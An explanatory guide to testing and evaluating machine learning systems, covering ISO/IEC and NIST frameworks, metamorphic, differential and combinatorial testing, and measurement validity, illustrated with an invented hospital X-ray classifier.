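# Testing and evaluating machine learning systems before deployment: guidelines for finding flaws

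## What testing means for ordinary software and for machine learning

Software testing is the practice of running or inspecting a program to find where its behaviour differs from what its users need. Machine learning testing has the same aim, but the system being tested learns much of its behaviour from data. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, defines it as any activity designed to reveal a bug. The survey defines a bug as an imperfection in the data, the code or the supporting libraries that makes the system depart from its requirements. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers who worked on ordinary programs, which are the easier place to start.

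### Testing an ordinary program

A test has an input, a program, an output, and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, explains the oracle with a function that returns true for leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose the function returns false for 1900. Judging that answer requires a source other than the function to show that 1900 was not a leap year. Here the source is the calendar rule, which is short and complete.

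The calendar rule is a requirement, and testers turn requirements into test cases. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 4* (2021) defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. The leap-year function needs very few test cases because the rule divides all years into four groups, and the program should treat all years within a group alike. A tester can take one year from each group: 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, with the expected results false, true, false and true. If the programmer forgot about centuries and checked only for divisibility by 4, the function passes on 2023, 2024 and 2000 but fails on 1900. The failure points to a missing condition, and adding it removes the flaw for every century year.

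Grouping inputs in this way is a specification-based technique. Testers can also work from the structure of the code, for example by choosing inputs that send the program down every branch, or from their experience of where programmers tend to make mistakes. Each approach has a measure of coverage, the share of a list of items that the tests have exercised. Coverage matters because, as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 1* (2022) notes, exhaustive testing is impossible in nearly all non-trivial situations. The standard instead recommends risk-based testing, in which testers analyze the risks to decide where to direct their effort.

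Testing proceeds by levels. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, a summary of part of a syllabus for professional testers, lists five of them. Imagine that the leap-year function belongs to a hospital's booking program:

- Component testing, or unit testing, tries the function alone.
- Component integration testing joins it to the calendar that displays free appointments.
- System testing takes the whole booking program, from login to confirmation letter.
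- System integration testing connects the program to the hospital's patient records.
- In acceptance testing the hospital's staff find out whether they can work with it.

An exit criterion is a condition, set in advance, under which testing may stop. For example, a team might require that all four leap-year cases pass and that the tests run every branch of the code. When a project goes through the levels in order, the exit criteria of one level are usually part of the entry criteria for the next.

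Programs change after they pass their tests, and each change calls for two checks. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 2* (2021) distinguishes retesting, which confirms that a correction removed the fault, from regression testing, which looks for new failures in parts the change was not meant to affect. After the century correction, running the function on 1900 again is a retest, while rerunning the old booking tests is a regression test. The expected results from last month's booking tests still hold because the requirement has not changed.

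These documents belong to one series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the engineers' association IEEE. Part 1 introduces the general concepts and sets no requirements. Part 2 describes test processes at three layers: the policies of the whole organisation, the management of a particular testing effort (planning, monitoring, completion), and the work of designing tests, preparing the environment, running the tests and reporting incidents. Part 3, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), supplies templates for the documents these processes produce. Part 4 covers techniques for designing test cases and their coverage measures. Parts 2 to 4 contain requirements for claiming conformance, although an organisation may claim "tailored conformance" if it describes and justifies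 what it left out. The series is intended for software of every kind, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply it to AI systems.

### Making and assessing a model

Suppose the same hospital wants software that sorts chest X-rays into "suspected pneumonia" and "clear", so that radiologists read the suspected cases first. (The example and its numbers are invented.) No programmer can write down a rule for recognising pneumonia from pixels, so developers collect X-rays that radiologists have already labelled and run a learning program. The program trains a component called a model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs agree with most of the labels.

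Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. The learning program uses only the first, the training data. Developers use the second, the tuning data, to choose settings such as model size or training length. Zhang and colleagues, like much of the field, call this set "validation data", but this has little to do with validation in the sense explained below. The remaining images form the held-out test set. Developers keep these out of both earlier steps because a model can do well on images it has effectively memorised, and because a developer who compares fifty settings on the same images will pick the winner partly by luck.

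Zhang and colleagues write down what the held-out set is supposed to estimate. Let *D* be the distribution of future inputs, *h*(*x*) the model's answer for an input *x*, and *c*(*x*) the true answer. The correctness of the model is the probability that the two agree:

*E*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Nobody can compute this, since the future images do not exist yet. Developers compute the share of right answers on *m* test images with labels *y*₁, …, *yₘ*:

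*Ê*(*h*) = (number of *i* for which *h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*) / *m*.

The second formula replaces the future images in the first with images already collected, and the true labels with recorded ones. However large *m* is, the estimate is only as good as these substitutes.

*Ê*(*h*), the model's accuracy, doesn't show which kinds of errors the model makes. Take a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of which show pneumonia. One model misses 40 of the sick patients and raises 10 false alarms. Another misses 10 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate, but a hospital would not consider them equally good. A program that answered "clear" every time would be 90% accurate. Sampling error also makes the 95% figure uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

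Researchers often leave such matters out. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, including 25 from a medical imaging conference, and found that 195 evaluated at least one model. The evaluations relied heavily on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data and on measures such as accuracy, which do little to distinguish one kind of error from another. They typically omitted error bars. The sample shows only what researchers publish, and a company preparing a product may well do more.

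Hutchinson and colleagues trace part of the trouble to confusion about the purpose of evaluation. A researcher may evaluate a model to learn whether one training method beats another, whereas a hospital needs to know what will happen when it uses the model with its scanners, software and staff. Together, these make up the machine learning system. The X-ray system includes the program that converts scanner files into images, the threshold above which a score becomes a flag, the reading queue and the radiologist. The system can fail even if its model is 95% accurate, because the converter inverts the greys of one brand of scanner, or because tired radiologists stop looking closely at anything marked "clear".

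### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collectively calls these four activities TEVV. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, describes NIST's current understanding of each.

**Evaluation** is the broadest term. It means using a clear, documented method to determine whether, or to what extent, something meets a set of criteria. The method can be quantitative or qualitative. The hospital is evaluating when it compares three suppliers' X-ray classifiers, even if it does so partly by interviewing radiologists.

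**Verification** means checking whether a product meets its specification. If the contract requires the classifier to flag 90% of pneumonia cases in an agreed set of images and return a result within ten seconds, the supplier verifies the product by showing that it does both.

**Validation** is evaluation against the intended use. The hospital validates the classifier by checking whether it gets sick patients' scans read sooner, with this hospital's scanners and patients. Unlike verification, this requires knowledge of the user and the setting, so a supplier can be able to verify a product but not validate it. NIST points out that the necessary knowledge is often split between the developer, who understands the model but may not know its uses, and the end user, who knows the context but lacks the technical insight.

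**Testing** is one of many evaluation methods. It measures characteristics of a system using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Examples include running the classifier on the 1,000 images and counting the right answers, or sending it 500 images at once to see how it performs under that load. An interview with a radiologist is not a test, because it is neither strictly specified nor repeatable.

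Most people in the field use "testing" more loosely. Under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, an open-ended hunt for failures also counts as testing, even if no one set the procedure beforehand. NIST has not settled the question, and in its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, it again asked for comments on how to define the four terms.

### Why the software recipe does not transfer directly

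Zhang and colleagues set the two kinds of testing side by side:

| | Ordinary software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bug may be | Code | Data and code (learning program, framework) |
| Behaviour under test | Stable as long as the requirement is | Can shift whenever the training data change |
| What the tester feeds in | Inputs to the program | Inputs to the model, a toy training set or even a learning program |
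| Who supplies the oracle | The developers | The developers, often with hired labelling firms |
| Measure of adequacy | Coverage, mutation score | Unknown |
| False positives among reported bugs | Rare | Prevalent |
| Tester | Developer | Data scientist, algorithm designer, developer |

(A framework is the library of ready-made algorithms on which developers build, and a mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch.)

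The left-hand column makes ordinary software look somewhat easier to test than it is. Conventional programs can lack oracles too, and Part 4 of the 29119 series already lists a technique for this, metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should after a known change in the input. Much of the contrast is a matter of degree, but as the X-ray classifier shows, the difference can be large.

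A machine learning model's behaviour comes from data as well as code. Programmers can test the learning program line by line and find nothing wrong, yet the model may still miss pneumonia in patients with pacemakers because the training set held almost no such patients. Testing components is of limited help, since a tester cannot divide the model into parts with separate jobs and check each one alone. NIST warns that methods based on decomposing a system, such as unit and integration testing, are often difficult to apply to AI or need adapting.

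The leap-year rule gives the correct answer for every year, but the contract for the chest X-ray system is only a partial specification. It sets a success rate over many images without defining the correct answer for any particular one. It probably also omits children's X-rays, images taken at an odd angle, and knee X-rays sent to the chest queue by mistake.

With no rule to consult, the tester often has no oracle either. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and notes that without an automated oracle a human has to decide. For X-rays, that human is a radiologist, who is expensive to employ and sometimes wrong. When the model and the label disagree, the label may be wrong, which is why the table describes false positives as "prevalent".

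Some tasks do have an exact oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model that answers questions about the choices open to a decision-maker in a formally described problem. A model checker, a program that calculates the consequences of each choice exactly, supplies the right answers. This works because the whole problem is described mathematically, which nobody can do for a patient's chest.

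Even when a test has an oracle, the oracle may be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for AI agents, argues that an oracle's faults stay hidden because every test run relies on it and no test checks it. For example, an oracle that computes the expected answer by replaying a reference solution on a live database can return the right value but leave the database in a state that corrupts a later reading. The study proposes planting faults in the oracle and observing the effects.

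Outputs may also vary between runs. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 1* (2021) defines a non-deterministic system as one that does not always produce the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. The trained X-ray classifier may well give the same output every time, but suppose the supplier adds a language model that drafts a sentence for the radiologist and picks its words partly at random. If the draft names the wrong lung in one run out of 50, a single run will miss the flaw 98% of the time, and ten runs will all come out clean about 82% of the time. One pass proves little, so the tester has to estimate how often the error occurs.

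Finally, a model's wrong output can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy as a combined effect of the training data, learning program and framework. For the pacemaker patients, the likely remedy is to gather more of their X-rays and retrain the model, which can change its answer to any image. Suppose the old model got 50 of the 1,000 test images wrong, and the new one corrects 25 of those but gets 15 others wrong that used to be right. Errors fall to 40 and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but 15 test cases that used to pass now fail. An ordinary regression test would stop the release. Applied strictly, that rule would stop many retrained models, including better ones, while a rule based only on average accuracy would allow whatever harm those 15 errors do. Ordinary software testing has no obvious third rule, and because the table lists adequacy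 as "unknown", there is no obvious exit criterion either.

### Four views of what a test is for

People who test machine learning systems have responded to these difficulties differently, depending on what they think a test is for. In the software testing view, a test compares what a system does with its requirements so that someone can find and fix the flaws. In the measurement view, a test estimates an ability or property, and the tester must show that the score measures it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* reflects this view in its concern for validity and reproducibility. In the attack view, a test is a determined attempt to make the system fail, and the significance of a pass depends on the skill and effort of the people who tried. In the fourth view, a test is evidence for a release decision. It supports or weakens an argument that the system is safe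 enough for a stated use, and a result that could not change the decision has little value.

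## Testing machine learning as a kind of software

Most of a machine learning system is ordinary software. In the hospital's X-ray system, a tester can check every program except the model against a specification in the usual way. Supporters of the software testing view conclude that testers should keep their existing methods and add to them where a model requires it. These supporters include many software engineering researchers and the ISO/IEC committees on software engineering and on AI.

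Much of what software testers do applies whether a program's behaviour was written by hand or learned from data. They decide which failures matter most, write down expected results before running a test, record what went wrong, and rerun old tests after a change. They have also long tested programs without an oracle. Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) that Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for this purpose in 1998, and that Meta, NASA and Google have since used it.

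A specific failure is also more useful to a developer than an average such as 95% accuracy, which doesn't show what to repair. If a tester finds that the model's answer changes with the brand of scanner, the team knows where to look and can rerun the same test on every later version. But the hardest failures occur in the model itself, so treating machine learning as software works only as well as the methods added to ordinary software testing.

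### What the ISO/IEC committees ask for

The committees' first attempt was ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), known as TR 29119-11, a technical report that offers information and guidelines. It identifies the oracle problem as the main challenge and applies the familiar test levels to AI. For machine learning, it discusses acceptance criteria, the quality of training and test data, and model updates. It also describes five approaches that need only a system's inputs and outputs. Three of them (metamorphic, back-to-back and combinatorial testing) are explained in full below. The others are A/B testing, which compares two versions statistically, and exploratory testing, in which the tester uses what each test shows to design the next. The report also introduces measures of coverage for neural networks, such as neuron coverage.

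The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, reviewed the report and found it superficial. For example, the report recommends that teams document and justify their choice of training data, and that experts confirm the choice for critical systems, but Johner could not tell from this what a manufacturer should do. The report also suggests testing for bias with "bias-free testing sets", which Johner calls almost tautologous. A team that could recognise such a set would already have solved most of the problem.

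Johner also disputes the report's claim that the desired output is often unknown. A manufacturer has to state for every test image whether it shows cancer, so an expected result exists. This is a fair point about labelled images, but it does not apply to the far larger number of unlabelled ones. ISO/IEC still lists the report as published.

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, requires organisations that follow it to test AI systems using the processes in Part 2 of the 29119 series and to document the work as Part 3 prescribes. They must also determine how to treat each risk that testing can address. Much of the rest of the specification is guidance on doing so.

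The procedure begins with a list of what could go wrong. The team looks for risks in the development and operating processes, the AI functions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. It estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, ranks the risks by the two combined, and chooses a treatment for each. For the X-ray system, part of the result might look like this (the entries are invented):

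| Risk | Where it arises | Test level | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The converter inverts the greys of one scanner brand | Inputs | Integration testing | Convert a known image from each brand and compare the pixels |
| The training set contains too few patients with pacemakers | Data | Data quality testing | Compare their share with the hospital's records |
| The model misses pneumonia in patients with pacemakers | Model | Model testing | Count missed cases among these patients alone |
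| Radiologists stop looking closely at images marked "clear" | Oversight | Acceptance testing | Put known pneumonia cases among the "clear" images in a trial |

TS 42119-2 adds two levels, data quality testing and model testing, to the usual sequence. They typically come after unit testing and before integration testing, and a system with several models needs both for each model. Unit testing keeps its usual meaning and covers the code beneath the model. According to the specification, it is essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use.

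At each test level, the team chooses test types and design techniques. Each test type targets one quality, such as security or the representativeness of the data, while design techniques generate the individual test cases. Dividing years into four groups to test the leap-year function was an example of a design technique called equivalence partitioning. Testing is not always the right way to treat a risk. The team can also accept the risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan, and treating one risk can make another worse.

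The introduction to TS 42119-2 describes three companion documents in the present tense, although none had appeared when ISO/IEC published it. The furthest along, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), covers methods that complement testing: formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a given property; simulation, for machines such as driverless cars; and evaluation, which includes benchmarking and checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. (NIST, by contrast, counts testing as one kind of evaluation.) The final draft went to a vote in July 2025, and ISO/IEC referred it back to the committee that October. According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, a second final draft entered formal approval in February 2026.

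ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on red teaming, including how to identify risks and ways to attack, and how to plan and carry out the exercise. It was registered as a project in April 2025 and is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover the quality, including the safety, of systems that generate text from a text prompt. Singapore proposed this part, and a working group has prepared a draft. Enterprise Singapore's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI and lists it on the agenda of a committee meeting in April 2026. Until Part 8 is published, a team testing a chatbot can take its process from the documents already published but has to find its methods elsewhere.

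### A metamorphic test from start to finish

Metamorphic testing replaces the question "is this answer right?" with "do these answers fit together?" Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for a program *f* as an implication between a relation on inputs and a relation on outputs. For two inputs it reads:

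*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If two inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, their outputs should satisfy the relation *R*ₒ. The tester takes a source input *x*₁, transforms it into a follow-up input *x*₂ so that *R*ᵢ holds, and runs the program on both. The test reports a violation when *R*ₒ fails. For a program that squares numbers, *R*ᵢ could be *x*₂ = −*x*₁ and *R*ₒ could be *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁), which the tester can check without knowing the square of either number.

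Now suppose the hospital has two kinds of X-ray machine: a fixed one in the radiology department and a portable one that staff wheel to patients too ill to move. Each prints a different marker in the corner of the image. A radiologist confirms that the marker is unrelated to whether the lungs show pneumonia. This gives the relation that the model should return the same answer for any two images that differ only in the marker. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

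The tester takes 5,000 unlabelled X-rays from the archive. A short program swaps each marker for the other machine's, which produces 5,000 follow-up images, and the model processes all 10,000. The model's two answers differ in 350 of the 5,000 pairs, a violation rate of 7%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. The tester also runs the unchanged source images a second time and gets identical answers, which rules out randomness in the model as the cause.

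Before reporting 350 flaws, the tester inspects 100 of the violations, chosen at random. In 20 of them, the patient's lung reaches into the corner and the new marker covers part of it. The images in these pairs differ in how much lung is visible as well as in the marker, so *R*ᵢ does not hold and the pairs are not evidence against the model. The other 80 violations are genuine. If the sample is typical, about 280 of the 350 are genuine, and the corrected rate is 5.6%. The tester changes the program so that it skips images where the lung reaches the corner.

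In 70 of the 80 genuine violations, the model outputs "suspected pneumonia" for the image with the portable machine's marker and "clear" for the other. The likely explanation is that the portable X-rays in the training data came from sicker patients, so the model learned to associate the marker with illness. A patient with early pneumonia who walks to the fixed machine is therefore more likely to end up at the back of the queue.

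The quickest repair is to blank out the marker before an image reaches the model. The violation rate then falls to zero, but this doesn't show that the model has improved, because it now receives two identical images in each pair. Accuracy on the held-out test set falls from 95% to 92%, which suggests that some of the model's correct answers had depended on the marker. The team retrains the model on images with the marker blanked out and gets 94%, which is within sampling error of the original 95% and does not depend on the marker. The team keeps the relation in the regression tests because the hospital's next scanner may print its marker somewhere else.

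The model may have given the same wrong answer twice for any of the 4,650 pairs that agreed. The program that answers "clear" for every image satisfies this relation and any other that requires two answers to be the same. To catch it, the tester needs labelled images or a relation that requires the answer to change.

### A second system, chosen conditions and checks on the data

Differential testing, or back-to-back testing, uses another system in place of an oracle. ISO/IEC calls this other system a pseudo-oracle and gives as examples an existing system and one developed by an independent team. The hospital could run 10,000 unlabelled X-rays through two suppliers' classifiers and ask radiologists to read only those on which the classifiers disagree. Since there are only two possible answers, one classifier must be wrong whenever they disagree.

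This method misses any image that both classifiers get wrong. Suppose each is 95% accurate and so makes 500 errors. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 25 images, and they would disagree on 950. If they disagree on only 600, they share 200 errors, and no radiologist will review those images. Two suppliers who trained on the same public collection of X-rays could easily have this many errors in common. The method is more reliable when the two systems are supposed to behave identically, for instance when a supplier compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware and wants to know which answers changed.

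Combinatorial testing helps testers choose inputs. Johner complains that the 2020 report does not explain whether the technique works for images. Testers can combine the conditions under which someone took the image, though combining individual pixel values would be hopeless. Suppose the hospital has four scanner brands, three age groups and three camera angles, and that patients may or may not have a pacemaker and may be standing or lying down. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Pairwise testing, the most popular form of the technique, requires only that every pair of values occurs together in some test. Twelve well-chosen combinations achieve this, which is the minimum because scanner brand and age group alone form twelve pairs.

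For ordinary software, one test per combination may be enough. A model usually fails on only some of the inputs for a given combination, so the tester might want 50 images for each, or 600 in total instead of 7,200. The twelve combinations may miss a flaw that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as one scanner brand, a pacemaker and a patient lying down. The technique also doesn't supply expected results, so the tester still needs labels or a metamorphic relation.

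Many checks on data, by contrast, have an exact oracle. Every file should open and have exactly one label. No patient should appear in both the training data and the held-out test set, because the model might then score well by recognising the patient. A pipeline test can convert one known scanner file twice, once with the code that prepared the training data and once with the code running in the hospital. The pixel values should match, and any difference means there is a bug that ordinary debugging can find.

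Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google collected checks of this sort in *The ML Test Score* (2017). Their rubric has 28 items in four groups of seven:

- **Features and data:** for example, a written schema states what values each input may take.
- **Model development:** the model performs well enough on every important subset of the data, and a simpler model would not do as well.
- **Infrastructure:** training is reproducible, and the team can quickly return to an earlier model.
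- **Monitoring:** the inputs computed in training and in live use have the same values, and predictions do not get worse.

A team earns half a point for an item if it runs the test by hand and documents and shares the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up its points in each of the four groups, and the lowest sum is its final score. A team with 6, 5, 4 and 1 points therefore scores 1, although its average is 4. This prevents a team from making up for absent monitoring with excellent data checks. The score describes how thoroughly a team tests, so a team whose model is often wrong could still score well if its tests keep detecting the errors.

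### From CheckList to language models

The ML Test Score gives testers little guidance on what a language model should be able to do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced a method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) to address this. The tester draws up a table whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, like a unit test. Templates generate the cases in bulk, so the tester writes the expected answer once for hundreds of sentences. An invariance test changes an irrelevant detail and checks that the answer stays the same. For example, replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should not change how negative the model rates it. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer a known way. Adding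 "I hate you" to a review, for instance, should not make the model rate it as more positive. The last two types are metamorphic tests, and of these two, only the directional type can expose a model that always gives the same answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The three services failed on 100%, 90.4% and 100% of test sentences in which a negation at the end cancels a negative statement ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"). Changing place names altered the answer in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases. The test sentences were written to probe weaknesses, so these rates do not estimate how often customers got wrong answers, but they do show that services already on sale could fail almost completely at handling a simple negation.

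The study also measured whether the method helps people test models. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Some worked unaided, some received only the list of capabilities, and some received both the list and the templates. Participants who received both wrote about twice as many tests as the unaided ones and found almost three times as many bugs. The list alone produced most of the gain in bugs found, which suggests that the unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about where to look. The groups were small, and all tested the same model.

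Since then, researchers have begun testing general language models. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and extracted 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using data for question answering, sentiment analysis, logical inference between sentences, and extraction of relations between entities. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and Terragni reports rates as high as 80% for some individual relations. All three models are now far behind the best available, so these percentages are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

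In one case from the study, GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence about a man playing music implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the sentence neither implied nor contradicted this, since the man could be playing at home. When the program paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the sentence did imply it. The test had no record of the correct answer, but reported a failure because the two answers conflicted.

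Cho and colleagues also compared metamorphic testing with conventional testing on labelled data. Labelled tests found more faults, but metamorphic tests caught 11% of the failures that the labelled tests missed. This can happen when a model answers the original, labelled question correctly but fails on a rewritten version that is not in the labelled set. Teams that have labels should therefore use both methods. Terragni advises teams that build on an existing model and have no labels of their own to begin with five to ten relations specific to the product, run them whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and track the failure rate.

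Agents are harder to test in this way because they carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search engines and databases, and many sequences of steps may be acceptable. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent's equivalent of source code includes its prompts, tool settings and choice of model, so a change to any of these calls for regression testing. *AgentAssay* combines three partial oracles: behavioural contracts, metamorphic relations and statistical comparisons with the previous version. Behavioural contracts are rules for the agent's conduct. For example, a hospital's booking agent might be required never to cancel an appointment without the patient's consent.

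The statistical comparison needs many runs. Suppose the old booking agent completed 90 of 100 trial bookings and the new one completes 84. The difference of six percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. Over 1,000 bookings each, the same percentages would differ by about four standard errors, and the team could be confident that the agent had got worse. Running an agent thousands of times is expensive, which is why much of *AgentAssay* is about reaching a verdict with fewer runs.

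Agents can also do the testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Synedrion, a system for writing tax software. One agent derives counterexamples from the tax statutes, and coding agents use them to correct the program. Another system, Sensei, uses simulated users to hold conversations with a chatbot and check that it stays consistent from one turn to the next. Such systems remove much of the labour of writing metamorphic relations by hand, but without a person writing them, a relation that misstates the law may go unnoticed.

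### When the relation is wrong

A violation shows that a model and a relation conflict, but the relation may be wrong. Terragni describes how this happens with language. A program meant to paraphrase a sentence may change its meaning, or a spelling error may turn one word into another. Two acceptable answers may also differ in wording, so the tester needs a way to decide whether they mean the same thing. The software that measures their similarity becomes part of the oracle and adds its own errors.

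These false alarms are common. When Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real failures. At an average violation rate of 18%, 1,000 tests would produce 180 violations, about 70 of them false alarms. Using a language model to change the inputs did not solve the problem. Comparable tests on older language systems had similar error rates, so the main cause is the ambiguity of language.

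The false positive rate varies widely around this average. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the study, gives a range of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. (A false positive here is a reported failure that is not real. TR 29119-11 uses the term for the opposite mistake, a reported pass that is really a failure.) Cho and colleagues found some relations that exposed many failures with few false positives. One swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and checks that the model reverses the relationship. A team can therefore inspect a sample of violations for each relation, as the tester did with the X-ray markers, and repair or drop the relations that perform badly. This takes some expert time, but much less than labelling every input.

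Supporters of the software testing view also reply that a wrong relation is worth finding. Suppose the X-ray team assumes that flipping an image left to right should not change the answer. The model's answer often changes, and a radiologist explains that the flipped images show the heart on the wrong side of the chest, where almost no real patient has it. The team has learned that its requirement was careless and can now decide whether the system should handle such patients or refer them to a person. Testers of ordinary software learn the same thing when an expected result turns out to be wrong.

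The objection is stronger when nobody looks at the violations, as when a team automatically blocks a release because the violation rate has gone up. If a supposed paraphrase changes a sentence's meaning, and with it the correct answer, a weak model may still give the same answer twice, which counts as a pass. A better model answers each version correctly and so violates the relation. Its violation rate can therefore rise because it has improved, and the team will find this out only if someone reads a sample of the new violations before rejecting the model.

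## Testing as measurement

If a violation rate rises because a model has improved, and the team concludes that the model got worse, the team has misread a measurement. There may be nothing wrong with the model or the testing software. Supporters of the measurement view think most errors in evaluating AI are of this kind, and that statisticians and psychologists worked out how to avoid many of them long ago.

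A hospital that tests a model on 500 archived X-rays wants to know how good the model is at its job, or how often it will be wrong next month. It can't observe either directly, so it relies on the score, much as we use the height of a mercury column to measure temperature. The hospital therefore has to find out what else affects the score, how far off it could be, and whether another team would get the same result. A mistake on any of these points can lead it to buy the worse of two models, even if every program ran correctly. Fixing individual failures, as software testers do, doesn't remove the need for measurement, because the team still has to measure whether the fix helped.

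*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that practitioners often confuse evaluation criteria with metrics. A criterion is the aspect of an output that matters, such as whether a translation is correct. A metric is a formula that puts a number on that aspect, such as the number of edits needed to turn the translation into a reference version. Practitioners who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion.

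NIST has evaluated AI since the late 1960s, when it began measuring how well machines identify fingerprints. In a draft on this work, NIST doubts that a single meaningful measure could cover all of AI, which is why its guidance concentrates on procedure. Government institutes from ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, set out a shared procedure in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network completed it in July 2026, and it is the network's first guidance document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

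### From an objective to a qualified claim

NIST's own procedure is AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that was open for comment until 31 March. The network's document still cites the draft. The two documents agree closely, but this is weak evidence that their advice is right, because they were not developed independently. According to NIST (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the meeting where the network reached a preliminary consensus, and the network then used AI 800-2 as a guide. Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which a program or another language model grades the answers.

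Suppose the hospital wants to assess the language model that drafts a sentence about each X-ray for the radiologist. (The numbers in this example are again invented.) The hospital first writes down its objective, because that determines which test it needs. Here it wants to choose between two suppliers, which requires a different test from deciding whether either model is safe to use.

Next, the hospital defines the construct, the ability that the test should measure. "Quality of drafts" is too vague. The network asks for a definition precise enough to apply, a note of what it excludes, and separate scores for any components. The hospital decides that a draft is correct if it agrees with the radiologist's report on the finding, which lung it is in, and how urgent it is. The hospital excludes writing style and children's X-rays. It scores the three components separately because a model could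 be excellent at identifying findings and still confuse left and right.

A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly either, check this by comparing scores on different tests. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the hospital tried ten models and their scores correlated more with the length of their drafts than with radiologists' opinions of the drafts, the test would probably be measuring length. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

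The hospital can now choose its test items. The network advises evaluators to inspect items manually where possible and to check their difficulty, since a benchmark on which every candidate scores 99% cannot show which is better. The hospital finds no suitable public benchmark, so it takes 2,000 X-rays from its archive.

The protocol fixes everything else: the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring. The network wants the same scoring for every model but is more flexible about prompts. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do, so a hospital interested in each model's best performance may write a different prompt for each. The hospital should also record which company ran the model, because providers sometimes save money by serving the same model at lower numerical precision, which can make it less capable.

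Adjusting a prompt until the score improves is a form of training on the test. The network calls failure to use separate data for this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests a three-way split as a starting point:

- An **exploratory set** of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A **tuning set** of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
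- An **evaluation set** of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the final run.

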